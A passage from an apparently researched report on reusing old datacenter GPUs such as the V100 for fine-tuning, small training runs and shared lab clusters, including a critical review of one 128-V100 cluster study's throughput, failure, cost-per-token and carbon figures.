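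The P40 does 16-bit arithmetic so slowly that the 8B job would take a month that way. Antigravity (2026), a report written by a Google DeepMind coding agent, describes fine-tuning a 70B model with QLoRA on four P40s. Bfloat16 produced an error and mixed 16- and 32-bit training crashed, so the agent did all the arithmetic in 32 bits. The report gives no training time or test results, so it is weak evidence that the method is useful. By the same formula, training the 70B model on 10 million tokens would take over eight days, because the four cards work one at a time.

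### Which training tools still work

QLoRA depends on the bitsandbytes library for its four-bit format and compressed optimizer. According to Hugging Face's *Installation Guide*, both work on Pascal and newer cards. The prebuilt Linux package for CUDA 12.6 includes code for the V100 and the P100, and the P40 can also run the P100 code. These cards have needed the PyTorch build for the same CUDA version since PyTorch 2.11.

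Setting up bitsandbytes for a V100 is harder on Windows than on Linux. The guide lists V100 code in the Windows package for CUDA 12.8 but not in the one for CUDA 12.6, so a Windows user has to compile bitsandbytes or stay on a PyTorch version older than 2.11.

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adding LoRA matrices to a model, runs wherever PyTorch does. Unsloth lists the V100 as the oldest generation its code-based version supports, though it says Pascal gaming cards work slowly. For its newer graphical version, Unsloth Studio, it lists only the RTX 30 series and later for training on Nvidia cards. In preliminary tests, *StatLLaMA* found Unsloth 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard trainer, so the code-based version is worth trying on a V100.

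Hugging Face offers no ready-made bitsandbytes package for the MI50. An owner can try to compile it with ROCm 6.3, the oldest release that bitsandbytes supports and the last before AMD dropped the card from its matrix library. Ordinary LoRA doesn't need bitsandbytes, and a 32 GB MI50 can run it on an 8B model. The 10-million-token job would take about 10 hours at half the card's peak 16-bit speed, though the MI50's software may well be slower than that.

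### What people have trained on old cards

Published training runs from 2025 and 2026 on V100s or older cards are scarce. The clearest case is *MergeRepair* (Dehghan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a software research study that needed only one 32 GB V100. It trained LoRA adapters, which are sets of added matrices, for two code-writing models, StarCoder2 and Granite. Each model got one adapter for fixing bugs and four for other programming work. Training took about 12 hours per adapter, so all ten would occupy the card for about five days. Merging adapters without further training then gave a small improvement in bug fixing, of up to 2.38% on the first attempt.

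Hosen's project used an even older card, the P100. He fine-tuned Mistral 7B with QLoRA to advise students who want to study abroad. Free cloud services limit session length, so he trained for one pass through the data on the P100, then moved only the adapter (about 100 MB) to a T4, a low-power server card from 2018, for two more passes.

The P100 took 5 hours and 47 minutes for 2,274 conversations, or 9.2 seconds per conversation. The T4 took 4.3 seconds per conversation, although its memory is less than half as fast. Hosen used larger batches on the T4, but its tensor cores are probably the main reason it was faster.

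Hosen reports peak memory use of 15.888 GB on the P100 and 14.741 GB on the T4. *Echocardiography Report Translation and Inference Based on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA Models* gives 14.741 GB as the T4's total memory, so both of Hosen's figures are probably the cards' capacities, and the job may have needed less. The echocardiography project fine-tuned 1B and 3B models on a T4 in 7 to 50 minutes per task, using less than 7 GB.

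The training ran successfully, but it made the student adviser worse. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, judged by another AI model, the original Mistral won 46% and the fine-tuned version won 18%. Hosen traced the problem to the training conversations, which an older Google model had generated, so a faster card would not have helped. Between 28% and 40% of the answers he sampled from those conversations contained a factual error. The fine-tuned model's output included the false claim that international students in Australia could get public health cover after six months.

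Poor settings can also waste days. In the forum thread *QLoRA Fine-tuning is Too Slow on LLaMA-based Model Despite BitsAndBytes Optimization*, a user expected training on a T4 to take 75 hours for 40,000 records, which were meant to teach the model to convert informal Persian to formal. That is 6.8 seconds per record, longer than Hosen's T4 took for a whole conversation. The estimate may cover several passes through the data. If it doesn't, the program was probably padding short records to a much greater length.

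### Reinforcement learning and small models from scratch

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its own answers. GRPO, a common method, generates several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the training time, so the V100's fast memory helps.

For small models, a few old cards should be enough. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) trained a 0.5B model on four 24 GB L4s, using two to generate answers and two to train. The L4 is a newer server card with about the same peak 16-bit speed as the V100 and a third of its memory bandwidth. Full training of a 0.5B model needs about 8 GB, not counting activations, so it would fit even on 16 GB V100s.

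Larger models take much longer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), GRPO on eight H100s took 12 hours for a 0.6B model and 38 hours for an 8B model. An H100 has about eight times the V100's arithmetic rate and 3.7 times its memory bandwidth, so eight 32 GB V100s would need roughly 6 to 13 days for the 8B model if the software ran equally well. The V100 lacks bfloat16, but that may matter less for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues for using FP16 in reinforcement learning because its finer precision reduces the differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them.

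A single V100 can also pretrain a very small model, that is, train it from scratch on general text. Training a 125-million-parameter model on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 1.9×10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 17 hours at a quarter of the V100's peak speed. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) measured 54 minutes for this job on eight A6000 workstation cards with FlashAttention and other optimizations, and 146 minutes without them. The V100 lacks some of these optimizations, so a full day is more realistic. The model would be useful for teaching or for testing an idea, but not as an assistant.

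### Why large-scale training does not fit

Cao and colleagues consider their 128 V100s unsuitable for training large models, partly because the cards exchange data slowly. NVLink carries 300 GB per second on a V100 and 900 on an H100. The slower link is less of a problem than this difference suggests, because the V100 also calculates only an eighth as fast as the H100 and so has less data to exchange each second. The worse bottleneck is the connection beyond each four-card board, where there is no NVLink.

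When several cards train the same model on different examples, they have to average their gradients after each step. For an 8B model the gradients take up 16 GB, and in the usual method each card sends about twice that. The transfer takes about 0.2 seconds over NVLink, 2 seconds through a PCIe 3.0 slot and more than four minutes over a gigabit office network. The calculation takes about 6 seconds if each card handles 4,096 tokens per step. Splitting the model among the cards, as full fine-tuning requires here, adds more traffic. With LoRA, the cards exchange only the adapter's gradients, which takes little more than a second even over the office network.

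Failures also disrupt training more than serving. When a card fails while serving a model, its part of the cluster stops, but other copies of the model can keep answering. In training, all the cards wait for one another, so a single fault stops the job and sends it back to the last saved copy. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents on one cluster in a year, or about one every six days, and a reset fixed 50 of them. At that rate, faults would probably interrupt a three-week run there three or four times, which is tolerable if the program saves its work every hour. For a 12-hour job on one tested card, the risk of an interruption is well below 1%.

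Running time is the firmest limit, and it already affects large fine-tuning projects. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) used 640 H100 hours to adapt an 8B model to financial work, which would take eight V100s almost four weeks. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes adapting Google's 12B Gemma 3 to Slovene, which took about 140,000 A100 hours on a supercomputer. Based on peak speed, the same work would take 350,000 V100 hours, or 16 weeks on 128 cards.

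Pretraining is much further out of reach. With 20 training tokens per parameter, 128 V100s could in theory train an 8B model in about three weeks, but the model would be far worse than current ones of its size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many. Training on that many tokens would take the same 128 cards almost six years, running at a quarter of their peak speed with no interruptions.

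## Building a shared cluster for a university lab or small company

The 128-card cluster that the Cambridge, Oxford and Quettaflop AI team built is the best guide to what a shared system of used parts can do and what it takes to run one, though some of its published speeds look calculated rather than measured. A lab can get useful capacity from far fewer old cards, because university researchers typically work with about four GPUs at a time.

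### What researchers have and how long they wait

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computing resources they could use. The typical respondent had four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer. The survey is small and was more than two years old by November 2026, when *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still used it to describe academic access to GPUs.

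Larger studies have since found similar numbers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. They also surveyed 229 lead authors and compared their answers with their papers. In 46% of the cases they could check, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, so counts taken from papers are probably somewhat low.

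The number of GPUs that language-processing researchers use has changed less than the GPUs' power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from the field's main conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more. The V100 was the most common type in the early 2020s, and the A100 replaced it from 2023. In 2025, the median paper's hardware had a peak speed of 1,248 TFLOPS, equal to four A100s or about ten V100s.

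The best recent data on waiting times come from Princeton. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers ten days in fall 2024 on a university cluster of 319 A100s. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs needing one GPU and two days for jobs needing several. Yet the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory, and most jobs reserved a whole A100 but left most of it idle.

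Three quarters of the single-GPU jobs at Princeton never used more than a fifth of the card's memory, and on average they kept less than a fifth of its computing units busy. A fifth of an 80 GB A100's memory is 16 GB, the same amount as the smaller version of the V100 has. Many of these jobs could therefore run on a $60 V100, provided the software still supports it, which would leave the A100s for people who need them.

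National supercomputers are the usual alternative for a lab without its own GPUs, but demand for them is rising. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) describes academics turning to the private sector. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the British government has promised to make its AI Research Resource, a group of shared supercomputers, twenty times larger by 2030. In the United States, Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023.

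More GPUs will not solve every lab's problem. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about finding talent and data than about computing power. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

### Old cards that universities already run

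Many universities already depend on old cards, though mostly ones they bought new and kept. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that V100s are still useful there for jobs that don't need newer features. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that some German institutions, including Paderborn University and Fulda University of Applied Sciences, let classes use systems retired from research. This could help other teaching-focused institutions, since only 8 of the 38 universities of applied sciences in the study had their own cluster, compared with 55 of 64 universities.

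However, researchers don't always want the old cards. Six universities in northern England jointly pay to run a system called Bede. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), demand for Bede's newer Nvidia machines exceeds their capacity, while its V100s have capacity to spare. This may be partly because the V100 machines have unusual processors that can't run programs compiled for ordinary PCs. A cluster with Intel processors would avoid that problem, but a lab should still ask its members what they would run on V100s before buying any.

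Used cards may make more sense where new ones are hard to get. One of Khandelwal's respondents, in Oman, described finding GPUs in the Middle East as "challenging".

### How the team built the 128-card cluster

Cao and colleagues paid about $200 per card in 2024, so the 128 V100s account for roughly $25,600 of the $32,000 total. That leaves about $400 for each of the 16 servers, including its share of the network switches. The team estimates that the same cluster would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. The cards would have cost $7,680 of that, leaving about $900 per server, more than double the earlier figure. The servers hold 4 TB of main memory between them, so rising memory prices may explain part of the increase, but Cao and colleagues don't break down either total.

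A small buyer will probably pay more. The anonymous V100 guide prices the older four-card Gigabyte server at $985, so 32 of them would cost about $31,500 without GPUs, processors, memory or power supplies.

Each server in the cluster holds eight 16 GB V100s on two boards, and NVLink connects the four GPUs on each board. Each pair of GPUs shares a 100-gigabit-per-second network card, and a slower fifth network card handles management and users' requests. Each server also has two processor sockets and 256 GB of main memory. At 300 watts each, the cluster's GPUs alone can draw 38 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary office can supply or cool.

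The team ran two rounds of stress tests, the first to remove parts that were faulty on arrival and the second to screen out GPUs likely to fail early. They don't report how many cards they rejected, which a buyer needs to know to decide how many to order. They also installed 10% more GPUs than they needed, based on a study of an older supercomputer that found about 90% of its GPUs survived five years. For 128 cards, that means 13 spares, which would cost about $780 at the 2026 bulk price.

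A lab that needs only a few cards can buy ones that a dealer has already tested. ServerPartDeals' *NVIDIA/HP Tesla V100 PG500-216 32GB HBM2 PCIe 3.0 x16* lists a refurbished card that the dealer has tested with gpu-burn and sells with a 90-day warranty.

### Splitting a model across the cards

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least nine 16 GB cards. There are two main ways to divide it. Tensor parallelism splits every layer among the cards, which all work on the same token at the same time. Pipeline parallelism gives each card different whole layers, and each card passes its result to the next.

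Suppose a model has four layers, each of which takes one card 1 millisecond to calculate, and four cards share the work. With pipeline parallelism, four users' requests (A to D) move through the cards like this:

| Millisecond | Card 1, layer 1 | Card 2, layer 2 | Card 3, layer 3 | Card 4, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | B | A | idle | idle |
| 3 | C | B | A | idle |
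| 4 | D | C | B | A |
| 5 | A, next token | D | C | B |

Each user waits 4 milliseconds per token, no less than with one card large enough to hold the whole model. But once all four cards are busy, the cards together finish a token every millisecond. With only one user, three of the cards would be idle at any moment.

With tensor parallelism, each card computes a quarter of every layer in 0.25 milliseconds. The cards then exchange data, typically twice per layer. If each exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds, a token takes 4 × (0.25 + 0.2) = 1.8 milliseconds. A single user gets an answer more than twice as fast as with the pipeline, but four users taking turns get fewer tokens in total. If each exchange took only 0.01 milliseconds, a token would take 1.08 milliseconds, and the four users would get almost as many tokens in total as with the pipeline.

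Cao and colleagues chose the pipeline partly because the V100's NVLink is a third as fast as the H100's. They also point out that an H100 can do about twice as many operations as a V100 for each byte it reads. The H100 therefore spends more time waiting for memory and gains more from having several cards read a layer at once.

The 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one board's four cards, so, as in training, the lack of NVLink between boards matters more than the slower NVLink within them. Data moving between boards has to travel over PCIe, which NVIDIA rates at 32 GB per second for the V100, or over the network. The pipeline needs only about 3 GB per second between cards, because each card sends just the output of its last layer. One of the cluster's fast network cards could carry four times that.

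The team also wrote its own program that uses the server's CPUs to move data between GPUs. Programs usually have the GPUs handle transfers, so both the sending and receiving cards stop calculating until the transfer finishes. In the team's program, the CPU fetches the input for the next request while a card works on the current one. The approach makes sense, but the team doesn't report the speed without it, so its benefit is unknown.

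### How fast the cluster is

The team tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of work. The prefill-heavy requests have 1,259 tokens of input and at most 128 of output. The decode-heavy requests have 199 tokens of input and up to 1,024 of output. The chat test uses 500 real conversations with short answers. The table gives total tokens per second, comparing the V100s with one newer GPU for the 8B model and eight newer GPUs for the 70B model.

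| Model and work | Small V100 group | 128 V100s | B200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prefill-heavy | 6,998 (4 cards) | 223,936 | 62,651 | 29,343 |
| 8B, chat | 672 (4 cards) | 21,504 | 43,911 | 9,312 |
| 8B, decode-heavy | 254 (4 cards) | 8,128 | 26,037 | 11,506 |
| 70B, prefill-heavy | 189 (16 cards) | 1,512 | 37,045 | 19,885 |
| 70B, chat | 440 (16 cards) | 3,520 | 41,857 | 5,265 |
| 70B, decode-heavy | 317 (16 cards) | 2,536 | 24,695 | 10,372 |

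The cluster does best on prefill-heavy work with the small model, where its 128 V100s process more than three times as many tokens as a B200. But on decode-heavy work, they process fewer tokens than a single H100.

The figures for 128 cards were almost certainly multiplied up from smaller tests. Each 8B figure is exactly 32 times the four-card result, and each 70B figure is exactly eight times the 16-card result. Real measurements would not match exactly in all six cases. Multiplying gives a reasonable estimate, since 32 separate groups can answer different requests without exchanging data. But the paper's text reports that going from 4 cards to 128 makes the 8B model only about 7.6 times faster. If that is the measured gain, the cluster would process about 53,000 tokens per second on prefill-heavy work, fewer than one B200 processes.

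It is also unclear which tokens the team counted. If all of the B200's 62,651 tokens per second were output, it would have needed more than four times its peak arithmetic speed to process the prompts as well. The figure must therefore include input tokens, unless the GPU reused cached prompts. The team may have counted differently for the V100s' 70B results, because those are lower for prefill-heavy work than for decode-heavy work, the opposite of every other machine in the comparison. If the team counted only output there, the V100s processed about eleven times as many tokens as the table shows.

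The software also makes the comparison harder. According to the text, the V100 results come from the team's own program, but notes under the tables list vLLM 0.6. The team also tested the H100 with that old version, but tested the B200 with the much newer 0.17. Current software would probably make the H100 faster.

Software may also partly explain the V100s' weak decode result. Each of the four cards holds 4 GB of the 8B model and can read it about 225 times per second. They produced 254 tokens per second, little more than one per reading. Serving engines usually process many requests together, so each reading produces a token for every request. These cards had enough free memory for well over a hundred requests, so better batching might make them several times faster.

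A 16-card pipeline also limits how quickly each user gets an answer. For each token, the cards must read all 140 GB of the large model, one card after another. At 900 GB per second, that limits each user to about six tokens per second, however many cards the lab adds. This is fine for classifying thousands of documents overnight but slow for conversation. Storing the model at four bits per weight would shrink it to about a quarter of the size and raise the limit to roughly 25 tokens per second.

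### What failed in a year

Of the year's 58 incidents, 32 were PCIe resets and 18 were software faults that the team fixed by restarting a program or a server. The other eight were hardware failures: five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

Cao and colleagues divide the eight failures by 128 GPUs to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but some of those failures were in other parts. The rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%. If both sockets in each server held a processor, 5 of 32 processors failed, or about 16%. A lab copying this design should therefore keep spare processors as well as spare GPUs, since a server failure takes eight GPUs offline.

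One GPU failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, or about five cards a year, and it may rise as the cards age.

The resets may be a greater burden than the repairs. They came about once a week, and the team doesn't say how long the servers were down. If nobody is available on a weekend, a fault that takes five minutes to fix could keep a server down for two days. With the 70B model, one stopped server would halt a whole 16-card group.

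### Companies that use or sell old cards

Quettaflop AI is the best-documented company in this field, because two of the six researchers behind the cluster list it as an affiliation and the cluster served real users for a year. Most other known cases are smaller. The lawyer's $9,450 server that Downing described has 12 V100s and serves one office. The company department that found four idle V100s used them for its own documentation.

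Other companies sell complete machines to people who don't want to build one. The $699 mini PC that Amir recommended is the Ramata P99S, and its 16 GB GPU appears to be a V100. A used V100 and an adapter cost less than half as much, so the rest of the price covers the computer and the work of getting the parts to run together. The P99S would suit one person trying out local AI better than an office, because 16 GB leaves little room for several long conversations at once.

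At the expensive end of the market, Tiny Corp sells a desktop machine with 768 GB of GPU memory and four refurbished MI300X cards, which are AMD data-center GPUs from 2023. Amir (2026) reports in *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM* that the machine sold out in three days at $60,000, and also reports a price increase of $29,000. The quick sale shows that some buyers will pay a lot for used cards with enough memory, but it doesn't show how many machines the company had to sell.

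### What sharing requires

A shared cluster needs a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them free GPUs. Princeton uses Slurm, which is free. Users tell it how many GPUs they need and for how long, but they estimate time badly. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20% of the requests came within a factor of two of the actual running time, and a third of jobs ran until they hit their limit. Short default limits, with the option to save a job and resume it later, would help a small lab shorten the wait for GPUs.

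Idle reservations also waste capacity. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that GPUs reserved for notebooks, interactive documents in which researchers write and run code, were idle more than 81% of the time. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) predicts average GPU use below 30% when each student has a separate machine. It classes a machine as idle when GPU use stays below 5% for half an hour, and a lab could use the same threshold to end forgotten sessions.

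The nvidia-smi tool is unreliable for finding underused GPUs. Its utilization figure shows only whether a GPU is doing anything, so a job that occupies one of an A100's 108 computing units can appear as 100% utilization. Nvidia's DCGM monitoring software shows how many of the units are busy.

Newer GPUs, starting with the A100, can be divided into separate sections so that several users can share a card without affecting one another. A V100 can run several programs at once through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, but a serious error in one can stop the others. The simplest solution is to give each job a whole card, which wastes much less money with a $60 card than with an A100.

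If people mainly want answers from a language model, the lab or company can run one copy as an internal service that combines everyone's requests into batches, so users don't need their own cards. Each user should have a separate account, and the administrator should decide who can read the stored prompts. In a law office or clinic, those prompts may be as confidential as client or patient files.

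Someone also has to maintain the machines. Allen and Taufer list technical staff among the resources that computing research increasingly depends on, and access to these varies between universities. A doctoral student who knows the cluster may do the job well for a few years, but before that student graduates, the lab needs written instructions and a second person who can restart the servers.

For most groups, one eight-card server is a more sensible start than a full cluster. It has twice as many GPUs as the typical project uses and, with 16 GB cards, 128 GB of GPU memory. One sixteenth of the team's 2026 estimate is about $1,400. At the retail prices in this report, two older four-card servers and eight V100s would cost about $3,100 without the processors, memory and power supplies they would still need.

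## Working out the cost and carbon of each token

On his blog, tymscar, Molnar counts "no per-token costs" among the rewards of running a V100 at home. No company bills him by the token, but each token still uses some electricity and some of the card's working life:

Cost per token = purchase price ÷ tokens produced over the card's life + energy per token × electricity price

The card's purchase cost per token falls as the owner uses it more. The electricity cost per token depends on how fast the card works and how much power it draws. Someone who asks a few questions a day pays mostly for the card, while the owner of a busy V100 cluster pays mostly for electricity.

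### A million tokens at home

Suppose a 32 GB V100 generates 30 tokens per second running a 27-billion-parameter model. The card draws 150 watts and the rest of the computer draws 60. A million output tokens then take about 9.3 hours and 1.9 kWh.

American households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kWh in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At that price, the million tokens cost about 35 cents in electricity. In Great Britain, the regulator caps the standard tariff at an average of 26.32 pence per kWh until the end of December (Ofgem's *Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026*), so the same tokens cost 51 pence. The cap will rise to 32.69 pence in January, according to Energy Saving Desk's *UK Energy Price Cap Winter 2026/27* (2026), which will raise the cost to 64 pence.

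Hosted services charge more than that for the model Molnar runs. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026), a page on a site that passes requests to competing hosts, lists six providers of Qwen3.6 27B, which charge $2.00 to $6.00 per million output tokens and $0.25 to $0.60 per million input tokens. The American owner's electricity costs about a sixth of the lowest hosted price for output. The six providers generate 19 to 87 tokens per second. Molnar's machine generates 32, which is faster than only two of them, including the cheapest, although he believes it is faster than most cloud services once network delays are included.

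The comparison is less favorable to home use with the newer Qwen3.8 27B. It has the same number of parameters, so it should cost about the same to run at home. OpenRouter lists it at $1.50 per million output tokens and only $0.035 per million input tokens, but in early September one provider there charged $0.45 for output. Compared with that price, a home user would save about 10 cents per million tokens after paying for electricity, far too little to pay for a card.

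The economics are even worse for reading prompts. At 150 tokens per second, a million input tokens take 1.9 hours and 0.39 kWh, which costs about 7 cents at American electricity prices. That is twice the hosted price for Qwen3.8, so someone who mainly summarizes long documents would pay more at home even if the card were free.

### Idle hours and shared use

The card's price adds to the cost of each token, and most private owners use the card for only a small part of the day. The table assumes a $900 card in a computer the owner already has, three years of use and the American tariff. Figures are per million output tokens.

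| Use | Card | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 1 hour a day, off otherwise | $7.61 | $0.35 | $7.96 |
| Writes 1 hour a day, left on all day | $7.61 | $2.67 | $10.28 |
| Writes 8 hours a day, off otherwise | $0.95 | $0.35 | $1.30 |
| Writes all day and night | $0.32 | $0.35 | $0.67 |
| Answers 8 requests at once, 8 hours a day | $0.18 | $0.10 | $0.28 |

To beat a hosted price of $2.00, the card has to generate text for about 4.6 hours a day for three years. To beat $1.50, it needs 6.6 hours a day. These hours include only the time spent generating text, and few people working alone need that much. An owner who later sells the card for half its purchase price needs only half the hours.

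Someone like Molnar, who already had a gaming card and needed only a second GPU, breaks even with less daily use. If a 16 GB V100 and its adapter cost $270 and the gaming card adds 100 watts, the pair becomes cheaper than the $2.00 price once it generates text for about an hour and a half a day.

Leaving the computer on is expensive. In the second row, the computer draws 60 watts when idle, and 23 idle hours use more than six times as much electricity as the hour of work. Electricity alone then costs more than the cheapest hosted Qwen3.6. That row excludes the idle card, and a V100 would add some tens of watts, so a light user is better off letting the machine sleep.

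Batching several people's requests has the opposite effect. The last row assumes that each of eight users gets 20 tokens per second and that the card draws 250 watts. Together they get more than five times as many tokens for about one and a half times the power. In *GreenLLM*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured Llama models on T4, V100 and A100 cards and found that energy per token generally fell as requests arrived faster, until the card approached its power limit. Hosted services can charge so little partly because they combine requests from many customers. An office of eight people would get some of this benefit, but would be unlikely to keep eight requests running at once all day.

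Besides cost, the need to control where data goes can be a reason to own the hardware. OpenRouter does not offer Qwen3.6 27B through its EU route, so a customer whose data must stay in the EU would have to find another host or run the model locally.

### Checking the 128-V100 study

Cao and colleagues report that, at cluster scale, V100s can be up to six times cheaper per token than H100s. That figure is for an 8-billion-parameter model on prefill-heavy work with cheap Chinese electricity, and it matches their results for a five-year life. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the V100s cost about one and a half times as much as H100s over three years. On decode-heavy work, the V100s lose their advantage with the small model but become cheaper than H100s with the large one.

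These results depend on three assumptions, about the price of the hardware, its power draw and how busy it is.

Cao and colleagues write in an appendix that their price for the 128-card cluster covers the whole system, but in their tables they use the $7,680 price of the GPUs instead of the full $22,000. They compare the lower figure with a B200 price that includes the server. Correcting the mismatch reduces the V100s' three-year advantage over the B200, with the small model on prefill-heavy work, from nearly 13 times to just under 8. The comparison with H100s is fairer because it leaves out the servers on both sides.

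Cao and colleagues multiply the servers' energy use by 1.2 to cover cooling and other overheads. They don't give a power draw for any card, but it can be calculated from their emissions figures. On the Chinese grid, which emits 584 grams of CO₂ per kWh, running the small model on four V100s emits 6.65 grams per million tokens, which corresponds to 0.0114 kWh. The four cards process a million tokens in 143 seconds, so they draw about 287 watts, or 72 watts each. The same method gives about 500 watts for an H100 and 700 for a B200.

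Without cooling, the V100's share is 60 watts, a fifth of its 300-watt rating, while the H100 and B200 figures are about 60% of those cards' ratings. The V100 figure is also 72 watts for both models and all three kinds of work, which suggests that the team assumed a single value instead of measuring it. That value is probably too low. In the small-model prefill test, each V100 performs about 28 trillion operations per second, more than a fifth of its peak, and the 60 watts also includes its share of the power used by the processors and memory. Molnar's V100 reached 150 watts while taking turns with another card.

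The next table repeats the calculation at higher draws, in dollars per billion tokens. It keeps the team's GPU prices and speeds, three years of constant use and the 20% for cooling. Electricity costs 5.56 cents per kWh, the Chinese price in the study's appendix. (The team's own cost tables seem to use about 4 cents for the Chinese grid and 6 for a Chinese wind farm, although the appendix gives 5.56 for both.)

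| Model and work | V100 at 60 W | V100 at 150 W | V100 at 300 W | A100 at 333 W | H100 at 417 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prefill-heavy | $1.00 | $1.95 | $3.54 | $5.42 | $6.93 |
| 8B, decode-heavy | $27.50 | $53.80 | $97.50 | $11.40 | $17.70 |
| 70B, prefill-heavy | $148 | $289 | $524 | $62 | $82 |
| 70B, decode-heavy | $88 | $172 | $313 | $101 | $157 |

At 150 watts, the V100s are still cheaper than the H100 for prefill-heavy work with the small model, though the H100 costs only three and a half times as much. They are no longer cheaper for decode-heavy work with the large model. Running the H100 at its full 700 watts would add at most about $4 to any of its cost figures, because almost all of its cost is the purchase price.

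Electricity prices shift the results in the same direction. At 12 cents per kWh, the study's figure for American industry, a V100 at 300 watts and an H100 both cost about $7.20 per billion tokens on small-model prefill, which is the V100's best case. The used A100 is the strongest competitor in most rows, and Cao and colleagues describe it as the most cost-effective choice for the large model.

The third assumption, constant full use, favors the newer cards. If a GPU works only a tenth of the time, its price is spread over a tenth as many tokens, which raises the cost per token much more for an $18,500 card than for a $60 one. At that level of use, V100s drawing 150 watts would cost about $144 per billion tokens on decode-heavy work with the small model, compared with $171 for an H100, provided someone switches the V100s off when idle. If each V100 and its share of the server drew 50 watts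 while idle, the cost would rise to about $250. A lab with irregular demand can therefore save money with old cards, but only if it shuts down idle servers.

Cao and colleagues also argue that V100 systems could be "extremely profitable", because the hosting company Together AI charges $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. At the American electricity price and 150 watts, prefill-heavy work on the V100s would cost $0.56 per million tokens, which leaves some profit. At 300 watts, it would cost $1.07, so the operator would lose money even before paying for servers, staff or idle time.

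### Two ways to count the carbon

A token's carbon footprint also has two parts. Operational carbon comes from generating the electricity, so it equals the energy used times the grid's emissions per kWh. Embodied carbon comes from manufacturing the hardware, and analysts spread it over the hardware's working life.

For the home example, 1.9 kWh at the American average of 393 grams per kWh comes to about 760 grams of CO₂ per million output tokens. On Québec's grid, which runs mainly on hydropower and emits 31 grams per kWh, the figure would be 60 grams.

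Cao and colleagues find that, for prefill-heavy work on the Chinese grid, V100s emit about 4 times as much carbon per token as a B200 with the small model and about 40 times as much with the large one. For decode-heavy work, their tables give ratios of about 43 for the small model and 16 for the large one, so 4 times is the V100s' best case. The first two ratios also depend on the 60-watt figure for the V100s. If the V100s drew 150 watts and the B200's draw stayed the same, those ratios would rise to about 9 and 100.

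Manufacturing contributes little to these totals. The team estimates that making a V100's chip and memory emitted about 14 kg of CO₂, and that the GPU's share of an eight-GPU server adds about 19 kg. The estimates leave out disposal and may miss some emissions from mining and materials, so the true figures are probably higher.

The team counts this carbon in two ways. The "extended" method assigns all of it to the card's second life, as if the card were new. The "zero embodied" method assigns none of it, on the assumption that the card would otherwise have gone to a landfill. The first method assigns too much, since the original owner already got years of work from the card. The second is generous for a card that several buyers want, because another buyer would also have kept it out of the landfill.

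The choice of method barely matters on the Chinese grid. With the small model on prefill-heavy work, the V100s emit 6.85 grams per million tokens by the extended method and 6.65 by the other. On wind power, at about 10 grams per kWh, they emit 0.31 and 0.11 grams. The 0.11 figure equals the H100's and is less than half the A100's, but it is above the B200's 0.07. It would rise to about 0.28 if the V100s drew 150 watts.

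When a used card really does replace a new one, it avoids the emissions from making the new card. By the same estimates, making an H100 and its share of a server emits about 53 kg. A V100 drawing 150 watts continuously on the American grid would emit that much in 37 days, after using 134 kWh. On wind power, it would take about four years. A hobbyist who runs the card for an hour a day on the American grid would take nearly two and a half years. Embodied carbon is therefore a much better argument for reuse at home than in a busy cluster.

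### Why other studies favor older GPUs

Two studies by overlapping teams reach conclusions more favorable to old hardware, mainly because they tested lighter workloads. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-watt T4 with the RTX 6000 Ada, a 300-watt workstation card from 2023. When answering one request at a time, the T4 used 28% less energy than the newer card with a 1-billion-parameter model and 20% less with a 7-billion-parameter model, but 1.4 times as much with a 3-billion-parameter model. A single small request left most of the newer card's arithmetic units idle, but the card still drew a lot of power. With larger batches, the T4 used up to 2.9 times as much energy as the newer card.

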